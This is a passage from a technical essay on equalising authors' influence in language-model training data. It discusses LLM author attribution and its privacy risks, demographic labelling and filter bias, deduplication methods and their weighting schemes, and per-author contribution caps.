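The authors who are easiest to identify are mostly the prolific ones, and they are the only authors who need to be identified for a cap to work. In the invented corpus, a cap of 400,000 tokens would cut the ten prolific authors' combined share from 50% to 7.4%. Identifying the other 1,090 authors would change nothing, since none of them exceeds the cap. Incomplete labels would weaken the cap, however. If a model recognised only 69% of each prolific author's text, the cap would not apply to the rest, and the ten would keep a 28% share.

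An author-balanced loss needs an author label for every document, and how the developer handles unlabelled text can make authors' influence unequal again. Suppose every document in the invented corpus has 1,000 tokens, a model identifies only the ten prolific authors, and the developer treats every other document as the work of a different person. The 90 middling authors, with 400 documents each, would together get 72% of the weight, instead of the 8.2% they would get if all authors were weighted equally.

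Wrong guesses are also a danger, because they assign one person's text to somebody else. Fable 5.2's confidence estimates can be used to filter out many of them. In the public texts, it was at least 25% confident in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. A developer who discarded the other answers would have correct labels for about 22% of the texts and wrong ones for about 3%. Without this filter, 27% of the labels would be right and nearly all the rest wrong.

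### Linking accounts across sites

Someone who uses different usernames on two sites counts as two authors, even if both sites keep perfect records. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well language models could link such accounts. They report recall (the share of true matches that the system finds) at a given precision (the share of its claimed matches that are right).

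In one test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. The system found about 55% of the matches at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision. An older statistical method found 0.1%. Another test split each Reddit user's film comments into two artificial accounts, one for the largest film community and one for smaller ones. The system found 8.5% of these matches at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. As with style, more text helped. Among users who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places, the system found 48% of the matches at 90% precision.

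The LinkedIn result probably overstates the risk to a careful user, because everyone in that test had publicly linked their two accounts. But the study dates from February 2026, and newer models may be better at matching accounts.

Linking accounts achieves little for a developer trying to balance authors. Failing to link two accounts only doubles a person's weight, a small error compared with the 92-fold error from splitting someone into 100 names. Even if accounts were linked at 99% precision, more than half of the people in the LinkedIn test would keep their double weight. Linking makes more sense against someone who deliberately runs many accounts.

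### Whether it could work on billions of documents

The developers of Olmo 3 had 38.8 billion web documents after filtering and before removing duplicates. Desai and colleagues published the cost of using many models to tell human writing from AI writing, on documents averaging 751 words. They used nearly the same instructions to ask who wrote a text, so these prices give a rough idea of what attribution would cost.

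| Model | Price per 1,000 documents | Cost for 38.8 billion | ICML reviews attributed correctly | Reddit comments attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $195 | $7.6 billion | 55% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $55 | $2.1 billion | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $13 | $490 million | 22% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $11 | $430 million | 38% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2.40 | $93 million | 5% | 5% |

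At these prices, almost no one could afford to label a whole web corpus with the best model, and labelling it with the cheapest one in the table would waste money. Removing duplicates first and skipping pages that already have bylines would lower the bill, and prices for a given level of ability may also fall. For now, labelling a sample is more realistic. Running Fable 5.2 on one document in 1,000 would cost about $7.6 million and could show whether a few recognisable writers dominate the corpus, but it would leave the other documents unlabelled.

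### The privacy objection

An index of who wrote what would be dangerous even if it were built only to balance a training corpus. Desai and colleagues note that whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse may depend on anonymity for their safety. Lermen and colleagues add that governments could use links between texts and their writers to find dissidents, and scammers could use them to tailor their attacks.

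An index of who wrote which text would make pseudonymous users easier to identify, even though anyone can already ask a model who wrote something. Lermen and colleagues argue that these users were once fairly safe because identifying each one could take an investigator hours. Their automated system did it for between $1 and $4 per profile. A finished index would bring the cost close to zero for everyone in it at once. To avoid creating this problem themselves, Lermen and colleagues released neither their matching code nor their processed data, and Desai and colleagues did not release any of the models' guesses about authors.

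Full equal weighting also puts more writers' anonymity at risk than a cap does. A cap requires labels only for heavy contributors, although many of these are ordinary people with busy pseudonymous accounts rather than public figures. Full equal weighting requires labels for occasional writers too. These writers are currently hard to identify because they have written so little, so a developer would have to remove their anonymity to give them more influence.

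Replacing names with arbitrary numbers is a partial solution. The index then records only that author 48,213 wrote a certain set of documents, which is enough for training but gives weak protection. If one document in the set is signed, it identifies the author of all the others. Even if none is, Ma and colleagues note that pseudonyms hide people's legal names but don't stop anyone from linking their texts, and a set of documents already grouped by author is much easier to link than a single document. Bao and Carpuat's jump from 2% to 93% shows how much an attacker could gain from the grouping alone.

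It is safer to group texts only in ways that a site already shows the public, such as by username, and never to connect those groups across sites. This gives some people double weight but creates no new links between texts.

The developer can also delete the labels after calculating the weights, but the weights can still link an author's documents. Under an author-balanced loss, each token's weight is inversely proportional to the number of tokens its author wrote. If someone wrote exactly 5,123,487 tokens, all their documents carry the same, probably unique, weight, and anyone who obtained the weighted corpus could group them together. Rounding the weights into a few broad bands would largely prevent this, but would treat authors slightly unequally. A cap that leaves out an author's surplus documents avoids the problem because it needs no stored weights.

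## Assigning text to demographic and regional groups

Balancing authors by group, such as region or dialect, avoids some of these problems. A label such as "Nigeria" reveals far less about a writer than an index of all their documents, and developers can take each group's target share from a census. But giving groups equal weight can still leave individual people with unequal weight, and who gains depends largely on which groups the developer chooses.

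### Equal groups, unequal people

Suppose 1,000 people in two regions wrote a corpus of 100 million tokens. The North has 900 authors who each wrote 100,000 tokens. The South has 100 authors, including a blogger who wrote 5 million tokens, as many as the other 99 combined.

| Author | Weight in ordinary training | Weight if regions count equally | Weight if authors count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
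| Each northerner | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| The southern blogger | 5% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Each other southerner | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

Giving each region half the total weight multiplies every southerner's weight by five, including the blogger's. This makes influence much less equal among individuals, and the effective number of authors falls from 292 to 16.

Now suppose the developer divides the North into nine provinces of 100 authors each and gives all ten regions the same weight. The South's share drops from 50% to 10%, and everyone returns to the weight they had in ordinary training. The blogger's weight falls from 25% to 5% only because the developer changed how the authors are grouped.

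Weighting regions by population would stop the result from depending on where the borders are, but it would leave the blogger with half of the South's share. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that group-based criteria ignore inequality within groups, and that people who belong to two groups may fare badly even when each group as a whole does well. A developer could balance authors within each region, but that would again require author labels.

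### What websites reveal about their creators

The fullest attempt to sort web text by its creators, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), relies on their descriptions of themselves. The researchers searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl for English-language websites with a page describing whoever runs them. They found 10.3 million such sites and paired each description with a random page from the same site.

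The researchers first separated individuals from organisations. They took a web address containing "about-me" or "bio" to indicate a person, and one containing "about-us" to indicate an organisation. For ambiguous addresses, they trained a classifier on features such as how often the page used different pronouns and how many people it named. The classifier scored 89.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. In total, they counted 7.7 million organisations and 2.6 million individuals.

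About three quarters of the sites therefore have no single creator with an age, gender or native dialect. A scheme that balances demographic groups has to leave these sites out or guess who on the staff wrote them. The individuals with sites aren't a cross-section of the public. A second model detected at least one self-described role, such as "I am a designer", on 77.7% of individuals' pages. The most common family of occupations was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, with 1.1 million sites.

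Country was easier to identify. Software that recognises place names, and distinguishes Alexandria in Virginia from Alexandria in Egypt, found at least one country for 63.2% of the sites. Domain endings such as .uk would have covered about 10%. Lucy and colleagues labelled each site with the country its description mentioned most. When they checked 200 pages by hand, 79% to 91% of the labels were correct, depending on how they counted. This implies that about 50% to 58% of all the sites have a correct country label.

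Lucy and colleagues chose not to label race or gender, because people state these less often on such pages and guessing would risk mislabelling them. They preferred to extract what people had said about themselves. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* also warns that tracking authors' demographics on a large scale would involve invasive surveillance. Country seems the most practical label for balancing web text, since people often volunteer it and organisations have one too. But even among these sites, which describe their creators, more than a third have no country label.

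### What filters remove before weighting begins

Developers usually filter web text before training, and group weights can only act on what is left. OpenAI filtered web text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, with a classifier that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest. With other factors equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, which suggests that it detected writing style more than accuracy.

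Lucy and colleagues tested ten quality and language filters on their set of websites. DeepMind's rules for Gopher removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. One language detector, set to remove about 5% of all pages, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but full of foreign names, which led the detectors to misclassify them, and others mixed English with another language. The filters generally favoured individuals' text over organisations', although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Subject matter also had a strong effect. A filter modelled on GPT-3's, set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, removed a third of home inspectors' pages.

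Later audits found similar disparities. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. In the paper's counts for C4, a widely used web corpus, a list of banned words removed about 37% of the documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language, but under 8% of all documents. But word lists may not be the main problem. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one such list removed between 1% and 4.2% of the mentions of named entities, while filters that compared documents with examples of good writing removed between 11.2% and 44.6%.

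In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual terms matched 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people, while a list of slurs matched a larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. Anyone can write about transgender people, so the audit shows which subjects the filters remove more clearly than whose writing they remove.

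If a filter removes 37% of a dialect's documents, raising the weight of the rest by 59% restores the dialect's total share but not the lost text. In C4, the remaining documents would be those without any banned words. A developer who wants balanced groups would do better to label text before filtering it and check how much of each group the filters remove.

### Guessing traits from the writing

When authors don't describe themselves, a language model can guess their traits from their writing, but short posts contain little evidence of those traits. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used 10,000 X posts, averaging 92 characters, by 1,000 people whose demographics they knew from a survey. Claude identified the author's race correctly 79% of the time, the same as if it had answered "White" every time. It did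 better than a constant guess on gender (69% against 54%) and slightly better on ideology, but not on the other six traits. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini declined to guess for at least three quarters of the posts.

Longer texts make these assignments more accurate. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their demographics, then gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. Its F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. These are averages, and in both studies the model recognised members of some groups much more often than members of others.

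| Trait | Text | Group recognised most often | Group recognised least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | One post | White, 96% | Mixed, Asian and other, 0–3% |
| Gender | Chat history | Men, 89% | Women, 50% |
| Country | Chat history | India, 95% | Pakistan, 53% |
| Age | Chat history | 18 to 24, 69% | 45 and over, 0% |

Claude also recognised only 17% of Black authors and 22% of Hispanic authors. Llama's explanations for its guesses relied on stereotypes, treating technical questions as male, fluent English as American and contemporary interests as young.

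Some newer models still make this error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on three handwritten exam answers, the most formal of which was by a 17-year-old. When matching the answers to their writers, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and DeepSeek V4 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. When asked to estimate the teenager's age without options, no model was right more than a third of the time. The study used only three texts, which ran against stereotype, so we can't tell from the results how common such errors are.

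Higher confidence did not indicate a better answer in five of Lee's six models. Discarding uncertain guesses works well for naming individual authors, but it may therefore do little to improve demographic labels. Deas and colleagues found the same weakness in an older dialect classifier. Native speakers of African American Language found features of the language in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50–60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of the texts rated above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

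Some traits are easier to infer. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), GPT-4o generally outperformed conventional classifiers at inferring people's politics. If a page has a byline, the name can help indicate the author's ethnicity. The usual method in the United States combines surname with address, and tends to misclassify minorities in wealthy neighbourhoods as White. Dasanaike (2026) found in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* that language models were more accurate and reduced this bias. But their accuracy depended on the setting, and was 99.2% for Indian members of parliament from seats reserved for particular communities and 64.3% for religious sect in Lebanese voter records.

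### What wrong labels do to the weights

If a developer used Llama's guesses about the ChatGPT users' gender to split the weight equally between women and men, and then equally among the people in each labelled group, the scheme would appear to work. Given the precision and recall that Zaman and Garimella report, actual women would receive about 48% of the weight. But a woman labelled correctly would count 3.3 times as much as a woman labelled as a man. Technical questions tended to produce the label "man", so the extra weight would go mostly to women who wrote about topics the model associated with women.

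Wrong labels can also hide a group's poor results. For example, a set of 1,000 texts might contain 100 from a minority with an average loss of 4.0 and 900 from a majority with an average loss of 3.0. If a classifier mislabels a random 20% of each group, it labels 260 texts as minority, and 180 of those are actually from the majority. The 260 texts have an average loss of 3.31, against 3.03 for the other 740, so the measured gap is 0.28 instead of 1.0. Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss, would then give most of its extra weight to majority texts.

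Wang and colleagues studied classifiers that must meet a fairness target for each group, such as detecting at least a certain share of true cases. They proved that if a classifier meets the target on the labelled groups, it can miss the target on a true group by at most that group's labelling error rate. This version of the result assumes that labelling errors don't change the group's apparent size. The example breaks that assumption because the minority appears 2.6 times as large as it is. Only 20% of minority texts are mislabelled, but 69% of the texts labelled as minority don't belong there.

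A developer who knows the error rates of the labels can calculate a group's true share of a corpus. In the example, 26% of texts have the minority label, which is given correctly to 80% of minority texts and wrongly to 20% of majority texts. Subtracting 20% from 26% and dividing by 0.6, the difference between the two rates, gives the correct share of 10%. A developer can therefore use labels that are too inaccurate for weighting individual texts to measure how well a corpus represents a group.

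### Training against every plausible assignment

Wang and colleagues propose training the model to do well under every group assignment that fits the known error rates. Applied to average loss, the idea becomes

minimise over θ: max_j max_{w ∈ W} Σ_i w_ij ℓ_i(θ) / Σ_i w_ij

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ_i is the loss on text i, and w_ij is the probability that text i belongs to group j. The set W contains every assignment consistent with the error rates, which the developer can estimate from a small sample with both true and guessed labels.

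In the example, the developer knows that 80 of the 260 texts labelled minority really are, along with 20 of the other 740. In the worst case, these are the 80 and the 20 texts with the highest losses in each group. Their average loss is at least as high as the real minority's, so reducing it lowers an upper limit on the minority's average loss without identifying which texts are the minority's.

Wang and colleagues tested two methods of this kind on income and credit data, with between 10% and 50% of group labels wrong. Models trained as if the labels were correct violated the fairness targets more as the errors increased. Both robust methods met the targets on average at every error rate, but they produced more mistakes overall. This increase in mistakes could be larger on web text, because the texts with the highest loss may be spam or garbled tables that belong to no neglected group.

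A related method handles labels that are missing instead of wrong. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) keep the known labels and consider every assignment of the remaining examples that gives each group roughly its known share. They prove that the highest loss among these assignments is very likely to be at least as high as the loss under the true assignment. For 10,000 texts and a tolerance of two percentage points, their formula gives a probability above 99.9%. They avoid guessing individual labels because a guess can misdescribe someone or reveal what that person wanted to hide.

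The method requires each group's share of the corpus as an input. A developer can estimate the shares from the labelled texts only if labels are missing at random, which is doubtful for websites, where people choose what to disclose. A wider tolerance protects against bad estimates but makes the worst case more pessimistic. Lokhande and colleagues tested their method on images and tabular data, so its overhead in language model pretraining is unknown.

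*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) is less pessimistic and counts each example towards every group in proportion to its estimated probability of belonging to that group. A text that is 70% likely to be from Nigeria would contribute 0.7 of its loss to Nigeria's total. This is simpler than searching for the worst assignment, but it depends on accurate probabilities, and the evidence on age and dialect suggests that classifiers' confidence scores are not always accurate.

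## Removing or down-weighting repeated documents

Removing repeated text, or deduplication, is the easiest of the four remedies to carry out because software only has to compare documents with each other and needs no labels for authors or groups. Most developers already do it, partly to save computing time and partly because training repeatedly on the same documents can damage a model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) measures this damage. Deduplication does not limit prolific authors who never repeat themselves, and many developers later restore part of the weight that copied text lost.

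### Three ways to find copies

Exact deduplication uses a hash function to convert each document into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code and different texts almost never do, so software can remove duplicates by keeping one document per code. Using such codes, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 139 million documents with at least one identical copy in the Pile, an older open corpus whose builders had deliberately repeated some sources. These documents formed 64.6 million duplicate clusters. Changing a single character gives a document a different code, so exact matching misses a copied article with a new date at the top.

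MinHash finds near-copies. For example, the sentence "The council approved the new bridge on Monday" and a copy that ends in "Tuesday" each contain seven pairs of neighbouring words. Six pairs occur in both sentences and eight occur in at least one, so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. Comparing billions of documents two at a time would take far too long, so MinHash reduces each one to a short signature. A hash function gives every word pair a random-looking number, and the software records only the smallest number in each document, then repeats this with other hash functions.

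| Word pair | Found in | First hash function | Second hash function |
|---|---|---|---|
| the council | Both | 52 | 71 |
| council approved | Both | 17 | 38 |
| approved the | Both | 88 | 64 |
| the new | Both | 34 | 90 |
| new bridge | Both | 61 | 25 |
| bridge on | Both | 45 | 57 |
| on Monday | First sentence | 73 | 12 |
| on Tuesday | Second sentence | 29 | 83 |

With the first function, the smallest number is 17 in both sentences, so they agree. With the second, it is 12 in the first sentence and 25 in the second, so they disagree. The sentences agree whenever the smallest of all eight numbers belongs to a shared pair, which happens with probability 6/8. The proportion of hash functions on which the sentences agree therefore estimates their similarity.

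Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used runs of five words and 112 hash functions, divided into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

which comes to 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 77% for 0.75 and 98.8% for 0.85. The software then joins the matches into clusters. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C don't match each other.

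Both methods work on whole documents, so they miss passages repeated across otherwise different pages, such as a legal notice at the bottom. Substring deduplication finds these passages using a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Repeated passages end up next to each other in the list, and software can then delete the extra copies.

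The pipeline that *Olmo 3* described in December 2025 applies all three methods in turn to pages from Common Crawl.

| Stage | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | | 38.7 billion |
| Exact | Identical documents | 12.8 billion |
| MinHash | Near-copies, such as pages that differ only in their headers | 9.8 billion |
| Substring | Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |

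Each distinct text had appeared about three times on average. The last stage eliminated few whole documents but cut 14% of the remaining text.

Even this pipeline can leave several copies of a text. To make the job manageable, the developers ran MinHash separately on 32 portions of the corpus, so they never compared documents in different portions. If 1,000 sites carried a press release under slightly different headers, and the copies fell into the portions at random, about 32 would remain, one per portion.

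Developers also have to choose which copy to keep. The Olmo 3 team kept the most recently crawled one, and Penedo and colleagues picked one at random. Neither rule favours the original, so the surviving copy of a blogger's post may come from a site that stole it. A developer who plans to cap or balance authors should therefore save the URL and byline of every copy before deleting any.

### The press release and the blogger

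Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents of equal length. Of these, 1,000 are copies of one company's press release, each from a different site. One blogger wrote another 1,000, all different, and 8,000 other people wrote one each. In ordinary training, the company and the blogger each get 10% of the weight.

Full deduplication leaves 9,001 documents. The company's share falls to 0.01%, the same as anyone who wrote a single page, while the blogger's rises to 11.1%. The effective number of authors rises from 50 to 80, still far below the actual 8,002. Removing the blogger's advantage would require a contribution cap or an author-balanced loss.

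Deduplication compares wording, not ideas, so if the blogger makes the same argument in 1,000 differently worded posts, all of them stay in the training data. So does every version of a press release that the company rewrites for each outlet.

### When removing more copies made models worse

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web dataset, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and got better models when they deduplicated each snapshot separately than when they removed near-copies across all of them. They had expected the more thorough method to work better. It started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, so a page in an old snapshot survived only if no newer snapshot contained a copy. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion of roughly 36 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of what remained scored little better than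 one trained without deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, including many copies of the same pages.

The researchers then trained two models on a snapshot from late 2013, one on the text that had survived and one on the text they had deleted, after removing copies within the snapshot. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting.

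A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online and recur in later snapshots, while junk often appears only once. Keeping one copy of each page cuts the weight of a good page that appears in 50 snapshots to a fiftieth, but doesn't reduce the weight of a page of keywords that appears once. Penedo and colleagues suggested that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing duplicates in clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing them from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

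Their experiments may understate the harm from keeping copies, because a small sample of a large corpus contains few repeats. They simulated a corpus in which every document occurred 100 times. A sample of 1 billion tokens contained almost no repeats, while in a sample of 1 trillion most documents occurred more than once. A model trained on many trillions of tokens would therefore process copies much more often than their test models did.

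Later experiments support the idea that copied text is better on average, but not the idea that models benefit from seeing the copies. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, chosen in different ways from a filtered web corpus that still contained many duplicates.

| How they chose the text | Average score on 22 tasks |
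|---|---|
| Documents at random | 44.4 |
| One copy of each text, then at random | 41.7 |
| One copy of each text that had at least seven | 45.8 |
| Whole clusters, with all their copies | 34.1 |

The random selection also contained few repeats, but it favoured text with many copies because each copy could be picked. This seems to explain why it beat full deduplication. The third method did better still, although it excluded more than 96% of the documents. The best result, 46.1, came from taking one copy of each document that ranked highly for both its number of copies and its score on an automatic quality classifier.

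Thorough deduplication can help, however. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, removed near-copies across all snapshots for nine languages other than English. Models generally improved, but the gains varied widely by language and were small or absent in some.

### Turning copies back into weight

Several developers now remove all the duplicates they can find and then repeat some of the remaining documents. *K2-V2* (2025), an open model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on web documents repeated according to how many copies of each were found. A document with 2 to 5 copies counts 3 times, one with 6 to 100 counts 5 times, one with 101 to 1,000 counts 8 times, and one with more than 1,000 counts 10 times. The press release with 1,000 copies therefore counts 8 times, compared with once under full deduplication and 1,000 times without any.

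A page with two copies counts three times, more than if the team had left both copies in. Small clusters like this make up far more of the final mixture than famous texts or mass mailings do. According to the published proportions, documents with more than one copy supply about 65% of K2-V2's English web text, while those with more than 100 copies supply only about 0.6%.

The team chose these weights by judgement and small trials. In their work on FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues object that such a scale gives the most weight to the most copied pages, which they found to be generally worse. They base their weights on their quality filters instead. For each cluster size, they calculate the percentage of documents the filters remove. The size with the lowest percentage gets a weight of 10, any size with a percentage above the overall average gets a weight of 1, and the rest fall in between.

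In most of the languages they checked, the filters removed the most among documents with no copies and documents with a great many. The press release would probably count once under this scheme, if 1,000 copies put it among the most copied documents, while a page with a moderate number of copies could count 10 times. The weights generally improved the models, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little. But all documents with the same number of copies get the same weight, so a mediocre page that passes the filters counts 10 times if it has the right number of copies.

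The Olmo 3 team ignored the number of copies and used a quality classifier to decide which documents to repeat. In one of the paper's examples, the top 5% of documents on a topic appear seven times and the bottom 40% are dropped. Having more copies of their work online therefore doesn't increase an author's weight in training, but a high quality score can increase it greatly.

Other developers deduplicate only partially, which also leaves widely copied text with extra weight. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, object that this hides an important decision in data preparation, where nobody can study its effects. They record how often each document occurs and use the count explicitly when choosing what to train on. Such counts are also useful to anyone trying to equalise authors, because unrecorded differences in weight are hard to correct.

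### Lowering weights instead of deleting

A developer can also keep every document and train on the repetitive ones less often. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, first train a very simple language model that predicts each token from the three before it. They use it to calculate how predictable each document is, since text with many copies becomes easy to predict. If p is the average probability that the simple model gives to a document's tokens (a geometric mean), the document's sampling weight is proportional to

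(1 / p)^T

where T controls how strongly the method favours unusual text. To save work, they sort the documents into 20 bands and give each band a single weight. In their main experiment, the least predictable band had 10 times the weight of the most predictable.

Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens, scored an average of 36.8 on 12 tasks with no reweighting, 37.4 with a version of the corpus deduplicated with MinHash, and 38.6 with SoftDedup. Models trained with SoftDedup also needed at least 26% fewer steps to predict test text as well as ordinarily trained models.

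SoftDedup is a weak way to equalise authors. The 1,000 copies of the press release can lose at most nine tenths of their weight relative to any other document, so together they still count for at least 100 times as much as a single page. The method also penalises people who write in common phrases, even if nobody has copied their work. It could help speakers of a dialect that is rare in the corpus, because their writing is harder to predict, but it would also give more weight to garbled text for the same reason.

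Another approach adjusts the number of copies of each passage. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) splits documents at line breaks and sentence ends, then counts each passage across the whole corpus. Even after MinHash had removed near-copies of whole documents, lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11% of the text. Most were menus, copyright notices, advertisements and other standard wording. Passages with only a few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

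They therefore keep most copies of a short, rarely repeated passage and few copies of a long or very common one. For a passage of L characters that occurs C times, the number to keep is

1 + (g − 1) · α, rounded up, where g = C · 0.97^(C − 1) and α = 1 − L/512 (or 0 if L is over 512)

The formula for g imitates a side effect of splitting a corpus into portions. If copies fall at random into about 33 portions, and software deletes every copy that shares a portion with another, g is the number that survives on average. It peaks at about 12, when a passage has around 33 copies, and then falls towards zero, though rounding ensures that at least one copy remains. In practice the method keeps some extra copies, because it doesn't delete stretches of under 100 characters.

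The table compares this formula, for a passage of 256 characters, with the weights for whole documents in K2-V2.

| Copies found | Count without deduplication | Count with full deduplication | Count in *K2-V2* | Copies kept by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues tested several methods on FineWeb-Edu, the most educational part of FineWeb. The average score on eight tests was 51.9 with no further deduplication and 51.5 after removing near-copies of whole documents, which cut the corpus from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. Starting from that smaller corpus, the average rose to 52.1 with every repeated passage cut to one copy, 52.8 with ordinary substring deduplication, and 52.9 with the new formula. The difference between the last two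 scores is too small to show that the formula is better. On a separate collection of web pages containing code, the formula raised the average from 38.0 to 41.4, but it was compared only with no deduplication.

All these scores measure ability on standard tests. None of the experiments checked whose habits or opinions the model picked up, so they can show how removing an author's copies affects test performance but not how much influence the author loses.

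### Whether copying is endorsement

The case for giving copied text more weight would be stronger if each copy meant that another person had read and approved it. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, come closest to testing this. They combined web datasets built by different teams and kept only the documents that appeared in at least two, treating each dataset that included a document as a vote for its quality. Copies within a single dataset didn't count as extra votes. Their Arabic selection scored 0.161 on a set of tasks, against 0.154 for the best single dataset, and their Turkish selection beat FineWeb2 by 5.5%.

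These votes come from dataset builders, though, and they aren't fully independent. CulturaX was built partly from a multilingual version of C4 that is also among the datasets, so agreement between the two may be one decision counted twice. Lack of agreement is also weak evidence against a text, because the best single Arabic dataset consisted mostly of documents that the others lacked.

Copies within a web crawl are even less like votes, because many arise when a crawler revisits the same page. The *K2-V2* team found that small clusters typically came from one page that changed slightly over the years, such as a staff list. Clusters of 1,000 or more usually contained standard text, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, that companies repeat across many platforms. Neither kind of repetition shows that readers recommended the text.

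The number of copies also depends on the crawler's schedule. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, built a corpus from Portugal's national web archive, which visits some news sites daily but crawls the general Portuguese web quarterly. The archive could save about 90 copies of an unchanged news article for every copy of a personal page. Removing near-copies within each collection eliminated about 80% of the documents. The researchers still give larger clusters of near-copies more weight, but cap the weight of very large ones because they are likely to be spam or standard text.

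If developers kept better records, they could tell whether a repeated text had been endorsed by many people or amplified by a single author. The most useful step is to count the snapshots in which a text appears separately from the websites that carry it, and Nijkamp and colleagues save both figures. A text that appears at one address in 80 snapshots has one publisher, while a text on 80 websites may have 80. The website count can still overstate endorsement, since one company can own many sites and a government can have the same scripted article reprinted across dozens of outlets.

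A developer would therefore also need to know who owns the sites and whether they copied the text by choice, by contract or automatically. Timing could help, because fifty copies within an hour suggest a news agency or a script, while copies spread over five years suggest that separate people found the text worth repeating. The developer would need the publication times on the pages, because crawl dates are too coarse. The 96 snapshots behind FineWeb2, for example, are about six weeks apart on average. Added commentary also suggests that a person chose to copy the text, although they may have quoted it to attack it.

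Without such evidence, it is safer to treat copies as amplification and count each text once. The number of copies can still help a developer judge quality, but it is a poor estimate of how many people agree with the author. If 80 unrelated people chose to repost an essay, an author-balanced loss could treat each repost as part of that person's own writing. The essay would then gain weight from the people who endorsed it, and its author would still get only one author's share.

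## Capping what each author contributes

Unlike deduplication, a contribution cap limits prolific writers even if they never repeat themselves. The best-developed caps come from privacy researchers, who try to keep a model from revealing anything about a particular person. They also add random noise to training, which accounts for most of the downside they report. A developer who only wants to make authors' influence more equal can leave out the noise.

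### A cap on the example corpus

The 400,000-token cap used earlier removes 46 million of the ten prolific authors' 50 million tokens, leaving 54 million tokens in the invented corpus.

| Authors | Tokens each author keeps | Weight of the tier without a cap | Weight of the tier with the cap | Weight of one author with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400,000 | 50% | 7% | 0.74% |
| 90 | 400,000 | 36% | 67% | 0.74% |
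| 1,000 | 14,000 | 14% | 26% | 0.026% |

The effective number of authors rises from 38 to about 180. In the earlier "soda" and "pop" example, an ideal model's probability for "soda" falls from 50.4% to 8.1%, so its most likely word becomes "pop", which most of the authors would write.

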